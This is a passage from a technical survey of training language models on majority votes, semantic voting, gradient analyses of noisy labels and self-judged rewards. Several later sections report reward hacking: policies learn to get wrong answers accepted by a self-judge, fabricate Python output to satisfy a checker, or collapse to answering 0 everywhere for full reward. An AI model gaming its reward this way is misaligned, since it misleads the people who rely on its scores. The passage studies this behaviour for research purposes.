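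The bound shows how the error falls as votes are added, but it overstates the number of votes needed. For $\rho=0.6$ and 65 votes, it allows an error of up to 27%, while the true error is 5%. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% from the bound alone would take 151 votes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 83 competition problems. With more rollouts, the labels varied less and validation accuracy was steadier, which is consistent with their analysis of sampling variation. However, results from one model and problem set are not enough to determine how many votes another task would need.

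With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a large vote with a probability below one half, as long as it is more likely than each of the others. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows a more general version of this. *CITE* (2026), a paper on statistical guarantees for voting, points out that the leading answer can be far ahead of each competitor and still have less probability than all of them combined. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and fourteen wrong answers have 5% each, a large vote will almost always be right. It will almost always be wrong if the correct answer has a probability of 45% and a single wrong answer has 55%, even though the model solves this second problem more often.

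In the eight-rollout example, the most common answer, 12, is wrong, so a filter based on the vote keeps the four solutions that end in 12 and discards all three that end in the correct answer, 15. If each rollout had a probability of 1/8 and its own adjustable score, fine-tuning on the kept rollouts would lower the probability of every correct solution.

Drawing more rollouts would make this label less likely to be correct. If the policy's true probabilities are 4/8 for 12 and 3/8 for 15, the correct answer, a single rollout is right 37.5% of the time. A vote among 64 rollouts is right only about 13% of the time, and a vote among 256 about 1%.

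### Thresholds on the vote share

A minimum vote share improves the labels only if wrong majorities tend to be smaller than right ones, which the formula for voting error does not guarantee. The prompts with $\rho=0.6$ and $\rho=0.4$ produce majorities of any given size equally often. With nine votes and a minimum of seven in agreement, each would pass about 26% of the time, and half of the labels accepted across the two prompts would be wrong. Vote share measures how likely another sample is to produce the same label.

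In practice, labels with a higher vote share are often more likely to be correct. *MILES* (2026), which builds a memory of reusable instructions from a model's own solutions, uses only labels with high agreement. On every benchmark tested with GPT-4.1-mini, those labels were more accurate than majority-vote labels for all questions.

Prasad and colleagues required at least four of eight votes in the first round of training on GSM8K, and about 5,300 of 6,700 training problems met their requirements for preference pairs. They chose this threshold by measuring accuracy on held-out problems. Raising it from 10% to 70% of the votes increased the difference in accuracy between the preferred and rejected responses from 18 to 68 percentage points.

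The right threshold also depends on how hard it is for two answers to match. In logic puzzles whose answer is a whole table, two rollouts agree only if every cell is the same. For these puzzles, Prasad and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts and accepted any puzzle on which at least two agreed.

A threshold set before training can become too lenient, because training on votes makes the model's sampled answers agree more often. In the second round of training, Prasad and colleagues raised the minimum vote share to 70% on GSM8K, 60% on MATH and 50% on the logic puzzles. Even a high threshold fails once wrong answers become unanimous. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 problems, the average vote share approached 100% while almost none of the labels were correct. A small set of problems with known answers can reveal this failure, which is undetectable from the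 votes alone.

Strict filtering also discards data, which may be why it did not help Qi and colleagues. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a model to compare responses to questions about images. Training on pairs built from a 16-way vote gave results 8.6% and 9.5% better on two benchmarks than training on pairs filtered with known answers. Voting kept more examples, and its performance fell when it was limited to the same number as filtering. In a similar comparison on AIME 2025, *MILES* found no statistically significant difference after removing labels that were confident but wrong. However, *MILES* trains small components that select instructions, so its result may not apply to fine-tuning a whole model.

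### Weighted votes and votes across several models

A threshold can only reject a wrong majority, but weighting the votes can sometimes select the right answer instead. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCOPE, which divides each response into steps and measures how strongly the model's predictions favour a few tokens in each step. It averages these measurements into a confidence score for the response, then adds up the scores of the responses that gave each answer. In one of the paper's examples, the most frequent answer had three of eight votes, but the correct answer won with two because its responses had higher confidence scores. In the case of 12 against 15, the three correct responses would need an average weight more than a third higher than that of the four wrong ones to win.

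Training with SCOPE raised Qwen3-8B's average on four maths benchmarks to 62.2%, compared with 58.2% from training on plain votes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose from 26.4% to 28.2%, although its score on MATH-500 fell. SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups that can receive different pseudo-labels, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of weighting. The 2022 experiments with PaLM found almost no benefit from weighting votes by each response's probability.

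Another approach is to add models that make different mistakes. If a second model answered 15 five times, 9 twice and 12 once, the combined vote would be eight for 15 and five for 12. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wisdom of the Crowd* with four models from different developers. Each model produced 16 rollouts per problem, and all four learned from one shared pseudo-label. In the main version, a model's votes counted for more if its own answers agreed with one another. In the comparison runs, each model learned from a vote among its own 64 rollouts, so labels in both setups came from 64 rollouts.

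All the runs used 700 maths problems without answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four maths benchmarks. The last row shows the accuracy of a joint vote by the four models.

| Model | Before training | Own votes | Shared votes, equal weight | Shared votes, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 39.8 |
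| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Joint vote | 48.7 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 50.9 |

The two models that had gained least from their own votes benefited most from sharing votes. But Qwen and InternLM did slightly worse with equally weighted shared votes than with their own, and only slightly better with weighted ones. Training the models on shared labels made their joint vote more accurate, while training each one separately made it less accurate.

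Yuan, Tang and colleagues explain the benefit of a joint vote by assuming that each model's errors are independent and average out to zero. But models from different developers may learn the same misconception from similar training data, and a joint vote would then reinforce it. Weighting each model by how often its own answers agree can make this worse, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets the largest weight.

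### Voting when answers cannot match exactly

Two good translations of a sentence rarely have identical wording, so counting identical answers would give almost every translation one vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggested in 2022 that voting could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of agreement. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, use similarity of meaning. They sample 64 responses per prompt, and a small embedding model converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups nearby vectors, and the method keeps only the largest cluster, $C$. Each response $y_j$ in the cluster then receives the score

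$$s(y_j)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\in C,\;k\ne j}\cos(e_j,e_k)$$

where $e_j$ is its vector and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The response with the highest score becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair, and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on translation into English and on summarisation, using six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with pairs based on the model's own grades and pairs based on its confidence. The table shows some of the results. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) or a reference summary (ROUGE-L).

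| Model and task | Before training | Own grades | Confidence | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, German | 16.4 | 18.3 | 7.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3B, German | 6.4 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Llama 8B, German | 20.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 7B, news summaries | 16.4 | 7.5 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3B, news summaries | 7.2 | 0.2 | 20.7 | 9.2 |
| Llama 8B, news summaries | 20.7 | 0.1 | 23.2 | 20.7 |

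Semantic voting matched or improved on the starting model in nearly every test and never caused a large drop. Its gains were sometimes tiny, and the confidence method worked much better for Llama 3B. Building the pairs took 0.1% to 5% of the time the other two methods needed, because the embedding model is small and the language model doesn't assess its own responses.

Reversing the preferred and rejected responses gave worse results than semantic voting, and in nearly all cases worse than no training. The improvement therefore came mainly from the direction of the preferences rather than from DPO training itself. Using clustering alone, with pairs that set a response from the largest cluster against one from the smallest, performed much worse. Leaving out the clustering step hurt Llama 1B, which produced many off-topic responses, but made little difference to Qwen 1.5B.

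Jiang and colleagues recommend at least 32 samples and a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. The choice of embedding model can also matter. With one alternative embedding model, Llama 1B's average translation score fell slightly below its starting level, while Qwen 1.5B improved by similar amounts with every one they tried.

Semantic voting favours the most typical response, so it shares the main weakness of counting answers. If most translations misread the same idiom, the correct translation may fall outside the largest cluster or at the bottom of the ranking. An embedding model may also place two sentences close together when they differ only in a number or the word "not", even though that difference can make a translation wrong.

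## Training on votes that are often wrong

When a model's most frequent answer to a problem is wrong, sampling more votes only makes the wrong label more certain. Reinforcement learning on labels that are often wrong can still improve accuracy, despite the apparent risk of entrenching mistakes. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on competition problems for which only 37% of its initial majority answers were right, and its accuracy on them rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

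### Test-time reinforcement learning

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, trains a model on the questions of a test without using the answers. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample 64 rollouts for each question from the current policy.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Choose 32 of the 64 rollouts, and give each one a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
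4. Update the policy on those 32 rollouts with GRPO.

The next step uses new rollouts and a new vote, so the labels change along with the policy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) introduces essentially the same procedure under the name Self-Rewarded Training. Earlier work on voting typically collected one set of labels and trained on it, so the result depended on the model's initial ability.

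In the eight-rollout example, the vote picks 12, but the correct answer is 15. Four rollouts earn 1 and four earn 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantage is +1 for each rollout ending in 12 and −1 for the three ending in 15 and the one ending in 9, which pushes the model toward 12 and away from 15. With an answer key, the advantage would be +1.29 for each rollout ending in 15 and −0.77 for each of the others.

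Zuo and colleagues trained separately on four benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC (an easier mathematics competition), MATH-500 and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
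| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small in science, and they varied by model. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct's score fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME but rose on the other two mathematics benchmarks. *TTVS* reran the method as a baseline, and the average over the same four benchmarks rose from 31.7% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 32.3% to 37.8% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

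Because TTRL trains on the test questions, these scores are not comparable with ordinary test results. Two other findings suggest that the model learned more than the answers to one test. First, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on any one of the benchmarks also improved its scores on the others. Second, votes can work as well as an answer key on an ordinary training set. Fang and colleagues trained two models on the same 7,500 MATH problems, with votes and with the answer key. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 49.8% with votes and 49.7% with the key, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.4% with votes and 74.8% with the key.

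Rewarding a model for matching the vote does not always improve it as much as rewarding it for matching the answer key. In the Self-Rewarded Training experiments, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from about 52% to 71% on MATH-500 with votes and to about 86% with the answer key.

### A model that beats its own vote

At best, training on votes should teach a model to give in one attempt the answer it previously needed a vote to find. Fang and colleagues describe this as a ceiling, where one round of training cannot raise the accuracy of single answers on the training problems above the majority-vote accuracy (maj@k) from before the round.

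He and colleagues and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) support this view with proofs that treat each prompt separately. Suppose the label stays fixed and training maximises the vote reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. If the majority answer starts with probability $m$, the best policy gives it a probability $m'$ such that

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{m}{1-m}$$

and leaves the ratios between all other answers unchanged. In the eight-rollout example with $\beta=1$, the probability of 12 rises from 50% to 73%, and that of the correct answer, 15, falls from 37.5% to 20%. On this account, voting can only reinforce the answer that the model already prefers.

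Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded the ceiling set by their initial majority votes. On MATH-500, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 from 66.4% to 85.2%, and its average accuracy on single answers also ended well above 66.4%. On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with an avg@16 more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. For maj@64 to rise, the majority answer must have changed from wrong to correct on some problems.

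Zuo and colleagues point out that the rewards were much more accurate than the labels. On AIME 2024, 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total. When the label was wrong, most wrong rollouts therefore disagreed with it and correctly received a reward of 0.

An update can be harmful even when reward accuracy is high. Suppose that 10 of 64 rollouts share a wrong answer and the other 54 all give different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 10 but correctly assigns 0 to the other 54, so its reward accuracy is 84%. If GRPO trained on all 64, each of the 10 would get an advantage of +2.32 and each of the others −0.43, so the largest advantages would all go to a wrong answer. An answer key would give every rollout a 0 and leave the policy unchanged.

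Part of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, and its responses to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. The model may have been failing to finish its responses or present its answers properly, and voting rewards only responses with a readable answer. After TTRL, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B just for putting its answer in a box also improved it, at least as much as training on labels that were all wrong.

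He and colleagues found improvement even when almost every vote was wrong. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on 32 problems for which its most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition set had improved. In a smaller test with a confidence reward, they trained on six problems one at a time. The rewards mostly favoured wrong answers, but the model began to solve two problems it had not trained on. Better formatting could explain some of these gains too. Still, the prompt-by-prompt proofs do not cover how training on one problem affects another.

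### How wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang base their explanation on this effect in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A language model uses the same weights for every problem, and each training step updates them using the sum of the gradients from all the prompts in a batch. The prompt-by-prompt account instead treats each problem as though its probabilities could be adjusted separately.

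Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a model's output on a prompt comes from that prompt's own gradient. The share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 prompts, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a batch of 64. Their measure of change grows with the square of the step size, so a share of 0.38% corresponds to a step about 6% as large as the whole batch's, which is still small. With eight prompts per batch, the shares ranged from about 3% to 30%, so the explanation is weaker for very small batches.

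The rest of the batch can therefore outweigh a wrong label. Wilson and colleagues analysed prompts from the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base and found that the majority answer was wrong on 76 of them. They estimate that the combined update from the votes still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of those 76 prompts.

#### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the sum of the gradients in a batch with gold rewards, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the sum for the same rollouts with vote rewards. The vote update splits into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

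$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp,\qquad R=\frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. The ratio $R$ is the misdirection, which turns the update away from the gold direction. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

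$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}},G_{\text{gold}})=\frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+R^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means training on votes undoes some of what gold training would do.

Now suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ prompts in a batch have wrong labels. Each wrong label adds an error to the update, and only the part of it at right angles to $G_{\text{gold}}$ causes misdirection. Let $\ell_e$ be the typical length of these error vectors and $c_e$ their alignment, which is roughly the average cosine between pairs of them. Let $\ell_g$ and $c_g$ be the same quantities for the gold gradients of individual prompts. Wilson and colleagues prove that

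$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{\ell_e^2}{\ell_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,c_e}{1+(B-1)\,c_g}$$

If the errors have no common direction, $c_e$ is zero and they add up like the steps of a random walk, so the length of their sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch. The gold gradients share a direction, so in large batches the length of their sum grows in proportion to $B$. Misdirection therefore shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, misdirection never falls below about $\varepsilon(\ell_e/\ell_g)\sqrt{c_e/c_g}$.

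For example, suppose that half the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same typical length, and $c_g$ is 0.02. The misdirection $R$ is then:

| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors ($c_e=0$) | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients ($c_e=0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Independent random mistakes are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each gold reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. Flipping 20% of the rewards therefore shortens the expected update to 60% of its length but doesn't change its direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable checkers, gives the factor for unequal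 error rates as 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones.

### Comparing rewards on the same rollouts

Only experiments can show whether real voting errors cancel. Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for each rollout, so they could compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same rollouts.

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different prompts, because each reflects a limited sample. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts into halves and calculated three cosines between updates from opposite halves: vote with gold ($X$), gold with gold ($Y$) and vote with vote ($Z$). The noise-corrected cosine is $X/\sqrt{YZ}$. It estimates how closely the expected updates agree, and it can slightly exceed 1 through sampling error. The results for five models before training were:

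| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Noise-corrected cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 | 0.988–1.006 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 | 0.965–1.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 | 0.968–1.021 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 | 0.921–1.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 | 0.940–1.073 |

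The measurements detected no difference in direction between the votes and the gold rewards in any model, but their precision varies. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the interval still includes an angle of about 23 degrees between the two.

The main comparison also leaves out prompts whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, because gold rewards produce no update on them. This removes some of the problems where voting does the most harm, in which the model never finds the correct answer but a wrong answer still wins the vote. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 164 of 256 prompts remained. With all 256 included, the noise-corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

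The voting errors on this model had almost no common direction across prompts. Before training, the average cosine between the gold gradients of different prompts was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The corresponding averages for the voting errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002, similar to those for random rewards.

Wilson and colleagues then compared votes with other rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They flipped some gold rewards at random and others by a rule that rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones. They also tested response length, a reward model trained on preferences, and INTUITOR, which rewards self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence in its next tokens.

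| Reward | Share of rewards that differ from gold | Noise-corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer with the most self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen rollout | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Reward model | – | 0.982 |
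| INTUITOR | – | 0.902 |
| Response length | – | −0.415 |

The two sets of 20% flips have the same error rate, but random flips left the update's direction unchanged, while the length rule turned it by more than 70 degrees because it favoured short responses on every prompt. The reward model and INTUITOR also favour certain kinds of response on every prompt, and their cosines correspond to angles of about 11 and 26 degrees respectively.

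How close a reward's update stays to gold depends on the size of its errors as well as their alignment with each other, as the formula for $R$ implies. The reward model's errors were slightly more aligned than those from the length flips, yet its update stayed far closer to gold.

The initial direction also predicts the outcome of training imperfectly. On Qwen2.5-7B, INTUITOR's cosine was only 0.54, or 0.96 after correcting for response length. But in earlier experiments that Wilson and colleagues compiled, INTUITOR raised that model's average on two maths benchmarks from 59.5% to 81.2%, compared with 79.0% for gold rewards.

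### Where gold training stays ahead

To follow the effect through training, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of prompts, once with rewards from votes and once with gold rewards. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. After 20 steps, the majority was right on only 35% of the prompts compared, but the votes still produced 98% of the gold part of the update. The angle between the two updates was 14 degrees.

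Those votes came from the current policy. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled the same rollouts with majority answers from the original model, 33% of the labels were right, almost as many as before, but the update contained only 63% of the gold part. This supports TTRL's practice of taking a new vote at every step.

Vote training also corrected majority answers on problems it never trained on. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the majority answer was wrong on 66 at the start. By step 20, it was correct on 13 of these (19.7%), compared with the 7.3% expected from sampling randomness. Only 3 of the 68 problems that started with a correct majority answer lost it.

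Gold rewards still produced the better model. On all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold rewards. The average accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold rewards. Training on votes therefore achieved about 90% of the gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the majority answer. It mostly taught the model to give its better answers more reliably.

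Small errors that add up over many steps could explain part of the gap. From step 3 to step 11, the voting errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030 with each other, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold gradients. The accumulated error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59, slightly faster than the power of 0.54 for a random walk with steps of the same sizes. The gold signal grew with a power of 0.76, so the error shrank relative to the signal over these nine steps.

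These were short runs on one model from a family that has improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The gradient comparison covers five models but does not account for how the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update. Agreement at individual steps also does not prove that two long runs will reach the same result.

### When the errors do not cancel

Experiments by other groups confirm that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately added errors to an otherwise exact checker. Randomly flipping a moderate share of its verdicts slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

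Wrongly accepted answers did lasting damage when the models could learn to produce them. Accuracy levelled off below the normal result when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", and fell almost to zero when it accepted any response containing "python". In the "python" case, the models had learned to write what looked like Python code and then invent its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's initial error rate did not predict which outcome followed.

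Even when errors cancel out, too little useful signal can remain. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose labels were all wrong answers generated by the same model. They had first removed the 16.4% of labels in an earlier "incorrect" dataset that turned out to be right or unreliable. The trained model scored 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on correct labels, and when allowed repeated attempts, it solved fewer problems than before training. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, this is probably an extreme case of shrinkage, since no prompt in the batch had a correct label. A majority vote usually labels some prompts correctly, and those prompts move the model in a useful direction.

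Wrong labels reduced accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiments, by about 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by more than 3 points on MATH-500 when 50% were. They argue that studies with random flips underestimate the problem, because a wrong label in a real dataset stays wrong each time the model trains on that question.

Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL for 80 passes over the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared gold signal outweighs the prompt-specific part of the gradients only in batches of more than about 37 to 66 prompts, so cancellation within a batch is unlikely to explain the whole AIME result. They also expect errors to build up when a model sees the same prompts repeatedly, as it does in TTRL.

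Results for individual problems fit that concern. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most of TTRL's gains come from problems the model could already solve. More problems went from right to wrong than the model truly learned, and they did not recover once the vote had settled on a wrong answer. In the AIME 2025 run from *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, almost all the labels were wrong and accuracy fell to zero. The more favourable count of 13 problems corrected and 3 lost came from outside the training set.

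Most later work on TTRL has tried to make the pseudo-labels more reliable, according to *MS-TTRL* (2026). The gradient results suggest that using many different prompts, replacing them often and taking labels from the current policy matter just as much.

Training on votes can teach a model to give the same wrong answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained this way on science questions. In one response, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel, and both responses earned the full reward because all the rollouts agreed. Fang and colleagues saw the same problem in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when they stopped removing questions with very low or very high agreement. The model scored 11.6% on MATH-500, compared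 with 52.6% when they kept the filter.

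## Scores and rankings from a judge

Majority voting works only when final answers can match, and a reward of 0 or 1 works only when responses are clearly right or wrong. Stories, summaries and general advice often meet neither condition. For example, two stories written for the same prompt may both be acceptable while one is much better. Training on such tasks needs a judge, which can either score each response or rank several responses.

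### Where a score comes from

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of reward model. A discriminative model reads a prompt and a response and outputs only a number. A generative model writes an assessment first, and the training code reads the score from that text.

Developers train a discriminative model on whatever labels they have. If the labels are right or wrong, the model learns to predict the probability of "right", and if they are ratings, it learns to predict the rating. If people have only said which of two responses they prefer, the model learns by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

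$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the score, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt wouldn't change the loss, so scores can't be compared across prompts. GRPO avoids this problem by subtracting the group's average score.

A prompted judge gets its scale from its instructions, and their wording can greatly affect how well its scores agree with human ratings. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B two prompts that both asked for a score out of five. One asked the model to choose among five described grades. Its scores put only 26.6% of response pairs in the same order as human raters did, and they correlated negatively with the human rankings. The other listed five criteria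 and had the model add a point for each one met, which raised agreement on pairs to 65.1%.

Judges also tend to use only part of their scale. Yuan, Pang and colleagues saw so many scores of 4 that they discarded some of them from the data used to train the model to judge. When two responses get the same score, the scores don't show which is better. Scoring each response several times and averaging makes ties less likely, because the average of three whole-number scores from 0 to 5 has 16 possible values, compared with six for a single score.

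### How group normalisation changes a score

GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. The effect of a one-point difference therefore depends on the other scores in the group:

| Scores of the eight rollouts | Advantage of the 9 | Advantage of each 8 | Advantage of the 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 9, seven 8s | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| One 9, six 8s, one 0 | +0.69 | +0.32 | −2.63 |
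| Eight 8s | – | 0 | – |

The advantages in the first row are the same as for one correct answer among eight with a 0/1 reward. If the judge gave the extra point arbitrarily, that response is still reinforced as strongly as a correct solution would be. In the second row, one terrible response shrinks the gap in advantage between the 9 and an 8 to about an eighth of its size in the first row.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A one-point difference then has the same effect in every group, but prompts where the judge's scores vary widely have more influence on training.

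Normalisation can make training favour behaviour with a lower average reward. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One always earns 0. The other earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. Normalised GRPO settled on the second action in all 20 runs, while a version without the division chose the first. Normalisation turns the small gain into a full-sized advantage in groups without a −20, and limits the penalty in groups that contain one. A style of answer that usually reads slightly better but occasionally contains a dangerous mistake could benefit in the same way.

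### A model that marks its own answers

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can supply reliable rewards for its own training without reference answers. Their method is also known as RLSR (reinforcement learning from self-reward). They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO, and a frozen copy of the same model judged each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The judge saw only the text inside the answer tags, so the policy could not influence the verdict with commentary outside them.

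The first task was Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle on which He and colleagues tested self-verification. Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts, from simple to very explicit. With all four, the judge soon rejected nearly every wrong answer. Under three of the prompts, the policy later found ways to get wrong answers accepted, and its true performance got worse without a drop in its reward. With the most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did with an exact checker.

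On simple integration problems, the judge rejected about 10% of correct answers and accepted about 10% of incorrect ones, but the policy kept improving. The judge gradually accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, because the policy was making fewer errors that the judge could detect.

Simonds and colleagues then had the model generate about 9,000 practice problems modelled on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, and train on its own judgments of its answers. It reached 43% on the exam, an improvement of 8% over the starting model, and then levelled off, which they attribute to the judge not changing. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 questions, so a difference of one percentage point is a fifth of a question.

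A stronger judge produced a larger gain. With GPT-4o as the judge, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning rose from 50% to 67%, and was still improving when the judge's cost ended the run. GPT-4o solved fewer of these problems than the model it was judging, so a judge can be useful without being the better solver. GPT-4o was also much less sensitive to the prompt's wording and harder to exploit. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether judges will improve at resisting exploitation faster than policies improve at exploiting them.

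Arithmetic can check every Countdown answer, and software can check most integrals, so neither task needed a judge. The exact check also revealed the exploits, because it gave Simonds and colleagues a true score to compare with the judge's. On a task such as story writing, researchers would see only the judge's rising score, unless people or a different judge regularly assessed a sample.

### Rubrics and reference answers

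A plain request for a score leaves the judge to decide what counts as good. A rubric lists the criteria for a particular prompt, and a reference answer gives the judge something to compare with. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, used both in one of the few direct comparisons of judge formats in training. They trained two models on 7,500 requests from real chatbot users, using a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The judge in every run was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. It supplied one of three rewards:

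- a score from 1 to 10 for the response alone
- a score from 1 to 10 based on a rubric that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for the prompt
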